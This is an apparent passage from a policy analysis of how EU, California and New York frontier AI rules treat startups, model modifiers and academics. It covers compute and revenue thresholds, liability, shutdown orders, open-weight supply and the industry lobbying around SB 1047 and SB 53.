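European officials also had to decide when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the "provider" of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

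For ordinary fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, the number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so a modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 5.2 trillion tokens and cost roughly $18 million. The billion-token job above would have to be about 5,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

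The threshold is much easier to reach when modifying a small model. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 operations. A third of that computing costs about $46,000, which many startups and some university groups could afford. Their duties would be fairly light, though. They would have to document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. Those outside the EU might also need a representative there. If they released the result as open source, they could skip the documentation and the representative.

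A modifier that exceeds the compute limit when changing a model with "systemic risk" must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment, testing and security for the modified model. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $4.6 million.

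The first draft was much harsher. In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, published *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). It proposed that modifiers take on basic duties at a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model. Someone fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed that threshold after 1.2 billion tokens, at a cost of about $4,200. The AI Office expected few modifications to reach it.

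At least one academic project had already exceeded the proposed threshold. In 2023, researchers from Princeton, the nonprofit EleutherAI and other institutions released Llemma, a mathematics model. They made its smaller version by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Code Llama on 200 billion more tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^21 operations, nearly three times the proposed threshold. Llemma falls well below the final rule's threshold, because 200 billion tokens is about 8 percent of what Meta had used to train Code Llama.

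The European Commission raised its proposed threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 operations. It explained that several models below the new threshold came from academic groups and research nonprofits and weren't representative of what the AI Act should cover. So the draft could have burdened small developers, and the Commission corrected it after a month of public consultation.

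The number of modifiers that cross the final threshold is unknown. The Commission wrote that "currently few modifications may meet" it and that the number may grow. The AI Office had assumed "few or no modifications" would reach its proposed threshold for systemic-risk duties. Both statements are officials' expectations, and neither document contains a count. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

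The EU may have recreated California's problem for modifications below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for these smaller modifications. The law firm takes this to mean that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The Commission's justification for the threshold supports this reading. Part of it was that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk, which suggests that the provider can foresee the effect of a smaller one. The California committee doubted that developers could do so under a threshold of nearly the same proportion.

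The EU's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so Meta couldn't rely on it for those. Meta's usual Llama licence wouldn't qualify anyway, because it requires very large companies to seek separate permission, and the EU's guidelines exclude licences with restrictions based on the number of users. The guidelines also exclude licences limited to non-commercial research, which could surprise a university group that chose one out of caution.

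### What negligence law already requires

People who modify models can be liable for harm even if no frontier AI rule applies to them. Under ordinary negligence law, a person who fails to take reasonable care must generally pay for the foreseeable injuries that result. If a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model to recommend drug doses without testing it, and a patient is injured as a result, the patient can sue the startup, which cannot defend itself on the grounds that it is small or that someone else trained the original model.

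A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified copy is in a less certain legal position. If a criminal uses the copy, the criminal's deliberate act may relieve the hobbyist of liability. But courts sometimes hold a defendant liable when that sort of crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness, and American courts have decided few cases of this kind about AI models.

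In its dispute with Scott Wiener over whether SB 1047 created new liability, a16z argued that existing liability for software is limited. It quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on how a contract can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That rule can help a software company when a customer loses money. It wouldn't help much in the catastrophes SB 1047 was about, because people injured when an attacker disables a water plant have suffered more than economic loss and usually have no contract with the developer.

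The firm was right that the bill would have added duties that applied before anyone was injured, but most of them would have fallen on the original developer. The bill would not have changed the existing liability of a startup doing ordinary fine-tuning, because its duties were written to apply in addition to those under other laws. Newsom's veto didn't remove that liability either.

Duties on the largest developers can help downstream developers. Williams and colleagues note that people who modify a model may lack the information they need to recognise its risks. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models for companies that build on them, although many open-source models are exempt. A startup that knows how a model failed its safety tests is better able to take reasonable care.

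The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it exempts most hobbyists but not startups.

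### When a court shuts down a model

SB 1047's June text would have let a court order the full shutdown of a covered model or the deletion of its weights. a16z warned that startups relying on such a model might "suddenly lose access". An innocent customer could not have controlled whether the model caused the harm or imminent threat that could lead to such an order.

The effect of a shutdown would have depended on how the customer used the model. If a startup's product sent requests to the developer's servers, the product would have stopped working. The startup could have switched to a competitor's model, but it would have had to rewrite its prompts and test the product again. If it had paid to fine-tune a private version on the developer's servers, it could have lost that too, because the shutdown extended to derivatives that the developer controlled.

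A startup running downloaded weights on its own machines would have been much safer from a shutdown order, because the developer didn't control those copies. The order was mainly a risk to customers of closed models. Open-weight users faced an earlier risk, that a company might decide not to publish its weights at all.

Customers have since experienced something close to this, though neither SB 1047 nor the FRONTIER Act was in force. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, and businesses that had built on those models lost access to them for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let a suspended developer demand a hearing but would give the developer's customers no similar right.

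### What small developers would lose

In June 2024 Bloomberg Law reported that people had downloaded Meta's open model more than a million times. Two months later The Markup reported over 300 million downloads of Llama. The two counts probably cover different sets of models. Neither measures how many startups depended on one, and a single engineer can download the same weights dozens of times.

Smaller developers and researchers still depend on models that large companies release. The Markup gives the example of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 and that laid the groundwork for later ones. Meta had already paid for the first 2.5 trillion tokens of training behind Llemma, a specialised mathematics model, so the Llemma researchers did not have to. A scientist who downloads weights can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while a company may change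 or retire a closed model at any time.

If Meta stopped publishing its models, the people who build on them would keep the ones they already had, but the loss would grow as newer closed models became more capable. A hobbyist might hardly notice for a year or two, because a home computer can't run the largest models anyway. The loss would matter sooner to a startup competing with products built on the newest closed models, or to an academic studying dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

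Those who build on a large developer's model could also turn to another supplier. Some of the best open-weight models took far less compute to train than the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, counting only the weights in use, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill's duties for derivatives wouldn't have applied to that model. But a startup that sells to the American government may not be free to use a Chinese model.

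### What decided the supply of open weights in 2025 and 2026

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill and Chinese models took the lead anyway, so the bill can't have caused their lead, though it might have widened it had it passed. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its new open-weight model on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The closest open competitors in Xiaomi's comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were also Chinese.

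Meta's retreat also happened without SB 1047 in force. In April 2025 the company announced Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model yet, which it said was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. By the rule of thumb, Behemoth's training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it even if enacted.

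That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). It also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, since a company spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI may not want to give its best model to competitors.

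OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019 on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of another of its models, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). The EU duties had then been in force for a year and California's SB 53 for seven months. The rules in force at the time didn't prevent either release, though they may still have imposed burdens.

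The best candidate for a withdrawal caused by regulation comes from Europe. a16z pointed out in its 2024 letter that Apple and Meta had both said they would hold back AI products from the EU because of its regulations. Apple's concern was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta had said it wouldn't offer its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Its licences for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 withheld rights to the multimodal models from companies based there.

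European startups therefore lost legal access to open weights that American startups could use. But Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta's complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. The GDPR isn't a frontier AI rule, although the episode shows that a large developer will withhold weights from small ones when it dislikes a law. No public evidence links a withdrawal of open weights to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's rules for the largest models.

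That record is a weak test of SB 1047's version of the duty. SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing a model because of what someone else might do with a copy, and New York's law isn't in effect yet. SB 1047 was the bill most likely to make a developer keep its weights private, but Newsom vetoed it, so nobody has seen how Meta would have responded.

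## Which companies the thresholds catch as costs and compute change

xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, the first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from a research group that tracks AI training. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and Grok-3 came out in February 2025.

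A threshold of 10^26 operations would apparently have caught xAI, a startup if judged by its age, before Google or Meta, but xAI had raised about $12 billion by then. When Guido Appenzeller calls a fixed threshold "a time bomb", he is also thinking of much poorer developers, who might one day be able to afford such a training run as chips get cheaper. Whether a law would cover them depends on what its threshold measures, such as compute or training cost.

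### Cheaper compute and larger training runs

Epoch estimates that the compute a developer gets for a dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, which means that the price of a fixed amount falls by about 23 percent. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep buying more. Spending on hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch expects that run to last about 13 percent longer each year for the next few years. Together these give yearly growth of

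3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4,

which is close to the 4.6-fold growth in Epoch's median forecast.

Epoch AI puts Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year from there, it would reach about 10^28 in early 2027. A startup that then trained a model just above 10^26 would have duties under SB 53, even though it had used about 1 percent as much compute as the largest run.

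SB 1047 would have treated that startup differently because it also had a $100 million cost threshold. The table assumes that the price of a run of 10^26 operations, about $140 million on H100 chips, falls 30 percent a year, somewhat faster than Epoch expects. It ignores inflation, which would have raised SB 1047's cost threshold slightly.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run that a compute test alone covers | Smallest run that SB 1047's two tests cover |
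|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | $98 million | 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $48 million | 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $24 million | 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 | $4 million | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

After about a year, the cost test alone determines whether SB 1047 covers a model, and a developer can train larger and larger models without meeting it. At Epoch's slower rate, that point comes after about 15 months, and a run of 10^26 operations still costs $38 million after five years.

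A startup with $30 million to spend on training could therefore be covered by a rule based only on compute in the early 2030s, but SB 1047 would never have covered it for a newly trained model. Legislators in California and New York later dropped the cost test, so Appenzeller's warning applies to the final laws. Such a startup would have only the lighter duties under those laws, because the heavier ones also depend on revenue.

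The warning is much weaker for hobbyists. One H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch expects the performance of leading chips to grow about 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would take roughly 27 years before a single chip could perform that many operations in one year. Appenzeller told a16z's podcast that AI chips had become a thousand times faster in a decade. Even at that pace it would take 13 years, and it would be a data-centre chip.

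Safety is another reason to leave a compute threshold where it is. Developers are getting better results from the same amount of compute, and Epoch cites estimates that this efficiency improves 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will therefore probably be more capable than Grok-3. If legislators chose the threshold because they feared what such a model could do, they have little reason to exempt it just because a smaller company can afford to train it.

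### How many models will pass 10^26

To forecast how many models will exceed the threshold, Epoch first projects the compute of the largest training run in each future year. It assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that run much as it was between 2010 and 2024. It then draws the expected number of new models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold.

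| Scenario | Largest hardware cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures include only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record on some test. Epoch counts a base model and its later refinements as one model, so a law that counted every released version would cover more models.

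The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but released over 40 of that size in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The number above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is growing in a similar way. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that might be.

Of those 33 models, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Eight had no numerical estimate, so the true number may have been higher. The median forecast was about 10 by the start of 2026. Epoch's list ends too early to test the forecast for 2027, and later counts will be less certain because developers now publish fewer details about training.

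Twelve companies made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The list includes younger companies, such as Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States, but no university or volunteer project. If there were still 2.75 models per company in 2030, the median forecast would imply about 85 companies with models above 10^26. That is probably too many, since established developers release new models every year, but even half as many would surely include some startups. At the two rates of price decline above, each company would have needed roughly $50 million to $65 million for its training run.

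Epoch concludes that a regulator with a fixed compute threshold will have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can change them.

### Young companies with billions of dollars

Appenzeller says some startups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in spend $100 million on training within their first 12 months. He thinks anyone who wants to build a competitive large language model will reach that sum, but a company that makes a music model may not.

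His colleague Matt Perault worried on the same podcast that a limit of $100 million with no time period would eventually catch every startup. The original RAISE Act did add up spending over a developer's whole life, but it counted only compute for frontier models, so a startup that spent $10 million a year on training smaller models from scratch would never have reached the limit.

The word "startup" covers companies with very different resources. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company raised $3 billion in less than a year, with about 20 employees, and had announced no product by the end of 2025. The EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise allows up to 249 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. An independent company with 20 employees and no sales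 would therefore qualify even if it had $3 billion in the bank.

That money would pay for about 20 runs of 10^26 operations. Safe Superintelligence hasn't said how much compute it has used, but if one of its models has passed the threshold, SB 53 gives the company only the lighter duties while it has no revenue. It wouldn't have to publish a report on the model until it released the model. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar, but under the original version, a single run that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million would have made the company a large developer.

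Epoch roughly estimates that Mistral, which three researchers founded in 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large 2. That is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion of its weights for each token. To reach 10^26 operations, Mistral would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the most any developer had reported by then. Mistral therefore had no duties under SB 53 at that point and would have had none under either version of the RAISE Act, but the EU presumed that its larger models posed systemic risk.

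Mistral could soon pass SB 53's revenue threshold too. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected more than €1 billion in revenue that year. If he was right, the law's full duties would apply to Mistral in 2027, less than five years after its founding, as soon as it trained a model above 10^26.

Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's servers. SB 53 counts compute separately for each model, so thousands of small fine-tuning jobs don't add up to one frontier model, however much the company spends on chips. The company would become a frontier developer only if it trained its own model above the threshold, and it hadn't announced such a model by the end of 2025.

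These companies could all afford to comply. A compliance budget of $1 million would add about 0.7 percent to the cost of one $140 million training run. Appenzeller's complaint about delay still has some merit, but a company with billions of dollars can hire someone to write a safety plan long before its revenue is high enough to require one.

### Fast-growing companies and the revenue test

Appenzeller and Perault think even a $500 million revenue threshold can catch a small company. They describe a company with tens of employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months of sales. According to a16z, SB 53 would put that company in the same compliance category as Google and Microsoft.

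That would be true only if the company had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, because revenue alone creates no duties under SB 53. A revenue rate also projects sales from the latest month or quarter over a full year, whereas SB 53 uses a company's revenue from the previous calendar year. If this company's sales had grown steadily from nothing, it would have earned about $310 million over the 15 months. It could pass $500 million the year after, so it might have some time to prepare.

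Perault acknowledges the reply that a company with $500 million can afford a lawyer. He mainly objects that a company with fewer than 100 people will still find the work harder than Google does.

### What each threshold gets wrong

Andreessen Horowitz's main argument for using revenue is that nobody can say what a modern AI model cost. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) gives the example of one of Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek's R1 model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the models cost close to $1 billion. They also estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts.

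SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only compute costs, so neither would have included the cost of Meta's research in a startup's total. The problem would be serious under a law that counted all the research behind a model.

Revenue is easier to measure, and a company usually has some only after it has released a product, but the threshold still has to be set at the right amount. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold as too low. They think a Texas legislator's figure of $100 billion would probably still separate startups from larger companies, but it would also have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had less revenue than that in 2025. On the podcast later that year, Appenzeller described half a billion dollars, which is also SB 53's threshold, as roughly the point at which most companies have lawyers and can cope with regulation.

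A group of academics was more sceptical of company size as a test. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two others to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary measures of company size could miss a developer like DeepSeek, which built a very influential model with a fairly small staff, and could catch a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

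The California report also advises against using training compute alone, since it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. According to the report, compute works best as an easy first filter. Tests of dangerous abilities and counts of a model's users are closer to the risks that legislators care about, but their results come too late for a duty that should apply during training. The report also mentions an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and many did nothing.

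SB 53 follows part of this advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The bill filters first by compute, then applies the kind of company-size test the report had cautioned against. This order avoids one of the report's objections, because an airline with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But the bill still doesn't cover DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold.

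Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2025. They would regulate companies instead of individual models, and suggest a company's yearly spending on AI research as a possible trigger for the rules. This makes sense for risks that don't come from one released model, such as weak security or a company's use of its own unreleased systems. A spending trigger would also cover a company like Safe Superintelligence if it spent enough, even before it had a customer.

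| What the law measures | Whom it can wrongly include | Whom it can wrongly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | In later years, startups and public research projects that repeat what is by then an ordinary run | Developers of efficient models, such as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Cost of training compute | Startups that put most of their investors' money into one run | Developers of increasingly capable models, as prices fall |
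| Company revenue | Large companies in other industries; small companies with very fast sales | Rich laboratories that sell nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence |
| Spending on AI research | Large companies whose research has little to do with frontier models, such as carmakers working on self-driving | Laboratories that get strong results from a small budget |

SB 53's mix of compute and revenue thresholds protects startups well, because the expensive duties apply only to companies that train a very large model and also have high revenue. Those duties don't cover a laboratory with billions of dollars and no sales. Legislators could close that gap by letting high research spending count as an alternative to high revenue, as Anthropic's framework of June 2026 does. That change wouldn't affect academics, hobbyists or ordinary startups, none of whom spend $1 billion a year on research.

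### Which companies SB 53 has covered so far

California doesn't make frontier developers register, so there is no official list of companies with duties under SB 53. The best public evidence of which companies are covered is the safety frameworks that the law requires large frontier developers to publish. Anthropic published one to comply in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and xAI did the same at about that time. OpenAI, Google and Meta had published voluntary safety frameworks before the law existed.

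All five companies have more than $500 million in yearly revenue once affiliates are included. Only xAI's status might have been in doubt, because its own sales were small when it trained Grok-3. But it merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue counts too.

No startup or university is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. Startups below the revenue threshold don't face the law's civil penalties, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. New York's law isn't in effect yet.

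The best-known accusation under SB 53 is against OpenAI, one of the largest developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied this.

Some smaller companies may be subject to the lighter duties without outsiders knowing. A startup that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but hasn't released it doesn't have to publish anything. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents developers report, but the summary won't name the developers.

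## Who spoke for small developers, and what happened when they were exempted

If concern for small developers drove the opposition to a bill, the opposition should have eased when legislators exempted them. This is a good test for opponents who said that startups would have to comply, but a poor one for those who feared that Meta would stop publishing its weights, because a size threshold exempts startups without changing Meta's duties. Someone who stayed opposed after an exemption may therefore have been consistent, depending on the harm they had described.

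### Who paid the speakers

Venture investors were the loudest defenders of startups. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in the companies they fund (Y Combinator takes 7 percent in its standard deal), so they lose money if a rule hurts those companies. Andreessen Horowitz also invested in larger AI companies. It led a €385 million investment in Mistral in December 2023 and joined a $6 billion investment in xAI five months later. Marc Andreessen also sat on Meta's board while his firm campaigned against SB 1047.

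NVCA (2024), the venture industry's trade association, wrote to the Assembly that August on behalf of investors and "the entrepreneurs they support". It counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. Those companies might care about AI law, but according to Wiener no publicly released model had yet reached the bill's compute threshold.

In New York, Andreessen Horowitz worked through the American Innovators Network, a coalition of venture firms and early-stage AI startups. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported that the network planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. In a memo to legislators, the network attacked the RAISE Act and two broader AI bills, and warned that students might face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. Because the network treated the three bills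 together, it was hard to tell which of them might affect students.

The trade associations had closer ties to the largest developers. Google and Meta both belong to TechNet, and Google is a corporate partner of the Chamber of Progress. Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy*, an issue of Politico's California newsletter, that Meta and Google had mostly let these two groups speak for them on SB 1047 until June 2024. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, whose members also include universities and startups.

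Some coalitions included both kinds of group. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signatories of a joint letter from August 2024. They included NetChoice, which has Google and Meta as members; the startup lobby Engine; and Chris Lengerich's Context Fund.

Several academic critics also had industry ties. The Markup points out that Fei-Fei Li used to be chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. In the summer of 2024 she was building a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Andrew Ng had joined Amazon's board that April. Andreessen Horowitz was an early investor in Ion Stoica's company, Databricks. Another critic, who told Bloomberg Law that the bill might protect Big Tech, belonged to an institute that takes money from companies such as Google and IBM.

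Supporters of SB 1047 had interests too. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was closely tied to one of the bill's sponsors, had co-founded a company that tests AI models for safety. After critics called his shares a conflict of interest, he said in July 2024 that he would give them up.

These ties are a reason to check what each person claimed, but they don't show that the claims were false. Whether Li was right to worry about universities losing access to models doesn't depend on her having worked for Google.

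### What Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote

Meta invoked small developers in its arguments more than the other companies did. On 25 June 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent lawmakers and Governor Newsom's staff a letter about SB 1047. It was the company's first public intervention on a state AI bill. According to Korte and Gardiner, he argued that the liability rules would discourage open releases and might leave startups with only a handful of models. He wrote that the bill would undermine the ability of startups and small businesses to compete.

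The $100 million threshold had been in the bill for 20 days by then. Sherman's argument was about what startups could download, so it didn't depend on whether the bill covered them. Wiener replied the same day that the bill didn't cover startups. That was true of almost all of them, but it didn't address Sherman's point.

Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta itself was the provider with the most to lose, so the same letter defended both the company's freedom to publish and its users' access to what it published. Those interests coincided as long as Meta wanted to keep publishing.

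Google's objections, as journalists reported them, were mostly about the industry as a whole. Its head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Google also warned, according to The Markup, that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft sent a long letter, but The Markup reports only that Microsoft said little in it about protecting whistleblowers, so it is unclear whether the letter used the startup argument. Microsoft's leaders did use that argument in their joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz.

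OpenAI barely mentioned startups in its letter of 21 August, which argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the models affect national security (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, referred to "start-ups and other smaller companies" once, in a sentence about who works in California. He worried that engineers and companies would leave the state, and he wanted AI developers to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

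In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill. That was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to giving California's attorney general and a new state board responsibility for risks such as biological weapons. Kwon didn't claim to be protecting anyone smaller than OpenAI, so the charge of hiding behind startups doesn't fit his letter.

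It fits OpenAI's 2025 letter better. When Chris Lehane warned Newsom that regulation might drive startups out of California, SB 53 already had a revenue threshold to exempt them. OpenAI asked that year that AI laboratories only have to meet federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. That would benefit the largest developers much more than a startup with no duties under the bill.

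### Small developers who spoke for themselves

More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, and no one has questioned their sincerity. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that their companies worked in fields including healthcare and finance. A company that sells software to hospitals is more likely to build on someone else's model than to train one using more than 10^26 operations. Its founders had very little reason to fear prison, but they had good reason to worry about losing access to Llama.

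Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, opposed SB 1047 in an August letter because it expected the bill to directly harm researchers, academics and small businesses that use open-source technology. One of its examples was MedAlpaca, a set of open medical models that are far too small for any frontier AI rule to cover. But their creators made them by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, which they could not have done if Meta had kept LLaMA private.

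Mozilla is hard to classify as either an ally or an opponent of Big Tech. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla says it has fought Big Tech for over 25 years and fears that the bill would concentrate AI in a few companies. It also gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. But Mozilla's argument was about open models, where Google had less at stake than Meta, and was consistent with what Mozilla had said about software for decades.

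Dane Grace, who works at the security company Brinqa, told SC Media that regulation like SB 1047 mainly hits "smaller, younger entrepreneurs". He thought it would keep out newcomers who wanted to build more ethical models.

Other small developers supported SB 1047. Academics who worked with open-weight models signed a letter in favor of it, and Elon Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass it. His company xAI was then 17 months old, and the bill would soon have covered it.

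In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of registered positions on SB 53. Supporters included Elicit, a startup that makes an AI research assistant, along with a laboratory at New York University and the University of California. The University of California stood to gain because the bill favoured it as the home of the public computing cluster CalCompute. All nine opponents were business or trade associations. The list isn't evidence that startups liked SB 53, since a startup with no duties under a bill has little reason to register against it, but the formal objectors at the end were not the small developers themselves.

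### Two earlier campaigns

European negotiators had heard similar arguments the year before SB 1047. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, whatever their size. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022, helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. By then he was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, which was about two months old. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the EU to regulate applications, not the underlying models. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding rules.

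The complaint had substance, because the Parliament's text would have applied to Mistral's first small models. The final compromise addressed much of it by reserving the heaviest duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk. News of Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Mistral came within days of the deal. In February 2024, Mistral released its most capable model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million.

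Some members of the European Parliament felt misled about a European open-source champion. The partnership doesn't prove that Mistral had been speaking for Microsoft, because a startup that wants weaker rules for itself can help larger companies without being asked. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. By then Epoch estimated that Mistral had trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the company was also defending itself.

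The Connected Commerce Council presented itself as a voice for small businesses, but it had a much weaker claim to speak for them. Google and Amazon paid for much of its work. In 2022 it campaigned against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill whose main test limited it to platforms worth more than $550 billion. Politico contacted 70 of the businesses the council listed as members, and 61 said they weren't.

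The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* says Google used the council again in California in 2025, and accuses the company of secretly mobilising small businesses to weaken privacy rules. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes behind-the-scenes opposition to one privacy bill, which would require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data.

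The signatories of Y Combinator's letter, by contrast, were real founders who had agreed to sign. The council's history shows that Google has been willing to pay for a small-business campaign against a law that applied to hardly anyone but Google and a few rivals, but it isn't evidence that Google did the same with SB 1047.

### SB 1047 after its amendments

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill before and after legislators changed it to accommodate startups, so its letters from the two periods can be compared. In March 2024, the Chamber and its allies began by arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would add to a confusing mix of laws (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024).

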